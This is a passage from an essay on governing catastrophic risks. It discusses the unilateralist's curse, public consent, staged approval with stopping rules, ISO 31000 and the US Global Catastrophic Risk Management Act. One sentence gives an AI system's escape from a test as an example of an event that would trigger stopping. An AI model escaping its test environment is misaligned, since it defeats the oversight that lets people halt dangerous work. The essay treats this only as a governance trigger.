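With twenty laboratories, it is 88%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Armstrong (2016) begins *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with a similar effect at auctions, the "winner's curse". The person who values the item most wins, and may well have overvalued it.

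Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence, allow for the chance that they are the one who has misjudged the danger, or defer to a group decision. If the five laboratories decided by majority vote, three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of going ahead would fall to 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would make going ahead by mistake almost impossible. But if the work were beneficial, and each laboratory had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, unanimity would block it 41% of the time.

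Voting works this well only if the laboratories' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same faulty safety study, they may all vote to go ahead.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support conformity, and points out that Bostrom and his colleagues conceded this. People acting alone have sometimes been right when everyone around them was wrong. But survivorship bias limits what this history can show about extinction. A sensible compromise is to require a group decision only for actions that could irreversibly harm outsiders, and to leave individuals free to criticise a project or refuse to work on it.

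### Who decides, and who consents

Cremer and Kemp argue that a small group with unusual moral views should not decide how to approach a danger that affects everyone. They want researchers to find out what the public values, through deliberation as well as surveys, and to give strong reasons before dismissing the public's moral intuitions. This is a precaution against relying on one moral outlook that may be wrong, and it does not assume that most people are right about ethics.

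Experts do have advantages, since they can understand the technical evidence, examine details too secret or dangerous to publish, and respond quickly when circumstances change. Public opinion about extinction is also unstable. In the survey based on Parfit's comparison, a short reminder about the long-term future changed many answers. Whoever chose the briefing material for a public deliberation could influence the participants just as easily.

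Experts may share the same training and interests, as CERN's safety reviewers did, and knowing how likely a disaster is does not qualify them to decide how much risk others should bear. It would be better for a representative public body to decide which benefits matter and how much risk is acceptable, and for independent experts to estimate whether a project meets that standard. The public body would also need to see the experts' definitions, because these can contain value judgements.

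Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen partly by lottery, have considered climate change. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens drew up 149 proposals for cutting emissions. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three and his government weakened others. In 2021 a Global Assembly of about 100 people from around the world presented its conclusions at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. Both assemblies showed that ordinary people can work through a complicated global problem, but neither had to choose an acceptable chance of extinction or had the power to enforce its conclusions.

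No assembly can give consent on behalf of eight billion people. Giving everyone a veto would not solve the problem, because some people would veto going ahead and others would veto holding back. Governments can still publish the risk before anyone takes it, give the people exposed to it some say through representatives, and make sure they share in the benefits. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention proposals to give future generations a stronger political voice.

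### Stages, stopping and review

Medical researchers often agree on stopping conditions before a trial begins and have an independent board monitor the results. In 2002 a large American trial of hormone therapy ended about three years early, partly because breast cancer cases had passed the agreed limit. Because the limit was set in advance, the researchers did not have to argue about how many cases were too many once the results came in.

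A catastrophic-risk procedure can likewise give a sponsor permission for one stage at a time, and the permission would expire unless an independent body renewed it. The conditions for stopping should name both a measurable event, such as an infection among staff or an AI system's escape from a test, and a person who can stop the work without asking the sponsor.

Decisions have to be reviewed faster than the harm grows. If infections double every three days, a committee that meets every two weeks may find 25 times as many cases at each meeting as it did at the last one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend preparing plans that people can carry out quickly and making sure the disaster cannot disable them. Instructions for a power cut, for example, should not exist only on a computer.

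Doing risky work in stages helps only if the early stages are safer than the later ones and produce useful knowledge. The first mirror bacterium might be as dangerous as the hundredth, and vacuum decay would come without warning. In such cases, the first stage has to be research that does not create the danger, such as tests on mirror molecules. Reviewers should also be able to relax restrictions, as happened after early research on recombinant DNA. Otherwise, researchers will have little reason to accept a temporary pause.

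### Two existing models

ISO 31000 is the International Organization for Standardization's set of guidelines on managing risk, last revised in 2018. An organisation using it sets its objectives and decides what kinds of risk it is willing to take. It then identifies and assesses the risks, chooses how to deal with them, keeps records, and reviews the results. At every stage, it should consult the people affected. The guidelines work for a hospital or a bank, but they include no numerical limits, and nobody can get a certificate for following them.

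ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. An AI company could follow every step of the standard and still accept a risk to humanity because it wanted to stay ahead of its rivals. It would have to consult outsiders, but they could not block its decision.

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and to add a strategy for catastrophes to federal emergency plans. According to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the Act defines an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction. A permanent collapse or dictatorship therefore counts only as a global catastrophic risk.

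The 2024 assessment by Willis and colleagues covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, it considers deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health. It concludes that global catastrophic risk has been rising overall and will probably keep rising over the next decade, although the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay the same or fall.

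Willis and colleagues focus on how each disaster might unfold and where people could intervene, more than on probabilities. They give figures where geology or astronomy supports them, such as one supereruption about every 15,000 years, or a 0.2% chance in 30 years. But they report estimates for nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%, and they doubt that asking experts would produce reliable numbers for very new dangers. Their approach avoids false precision, but a regulator still needs at least a rough range to judge whether a project is safe enough.

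The assessment also lacks a defence that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would look for. For AI, it lists measures such as pausing development, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions and retaining the ability to undo changes to a system, but it marks response and recovery "not applicable" because the possible disasters are too uncertain. Governments could still prepare for some effects without knowing the exact cause, for instance by planning how to keep food, water and communications available if computer networks fail.

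| Part of the procedure | ISO 31000 | US Act and 2024 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | the organisation compares its own | lists measures but does not choose among them |
| How harm would spread | the organisation chooses a method | describes this for six dangers |
| Acceptable level of risk | the organisation decides | none |
| Shared limit for all actors | none | none |
| Power to stop other actors | none | none |
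| Role of the public | consultation | through Congress |
| Review | continual | a new report every ten years |

Willis and colleagues say their work mainly covers the early stages of risk governance and leaves for later the question of which risks are tolerable. The ten-year interval would make sense for supervolcanoes but is far too long for AI, since the 2022 forecasts of AI progress proved badly wrong within three years.

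An agency could combine the Act's broad view of the danger with ISO 31000's continual review, but it would still need a limit on the total risk and the legal power to enforce it. Under the Act, FEMA can plan how to feed survivors but cannot stop a private laboratory from making a mirror bacterium.
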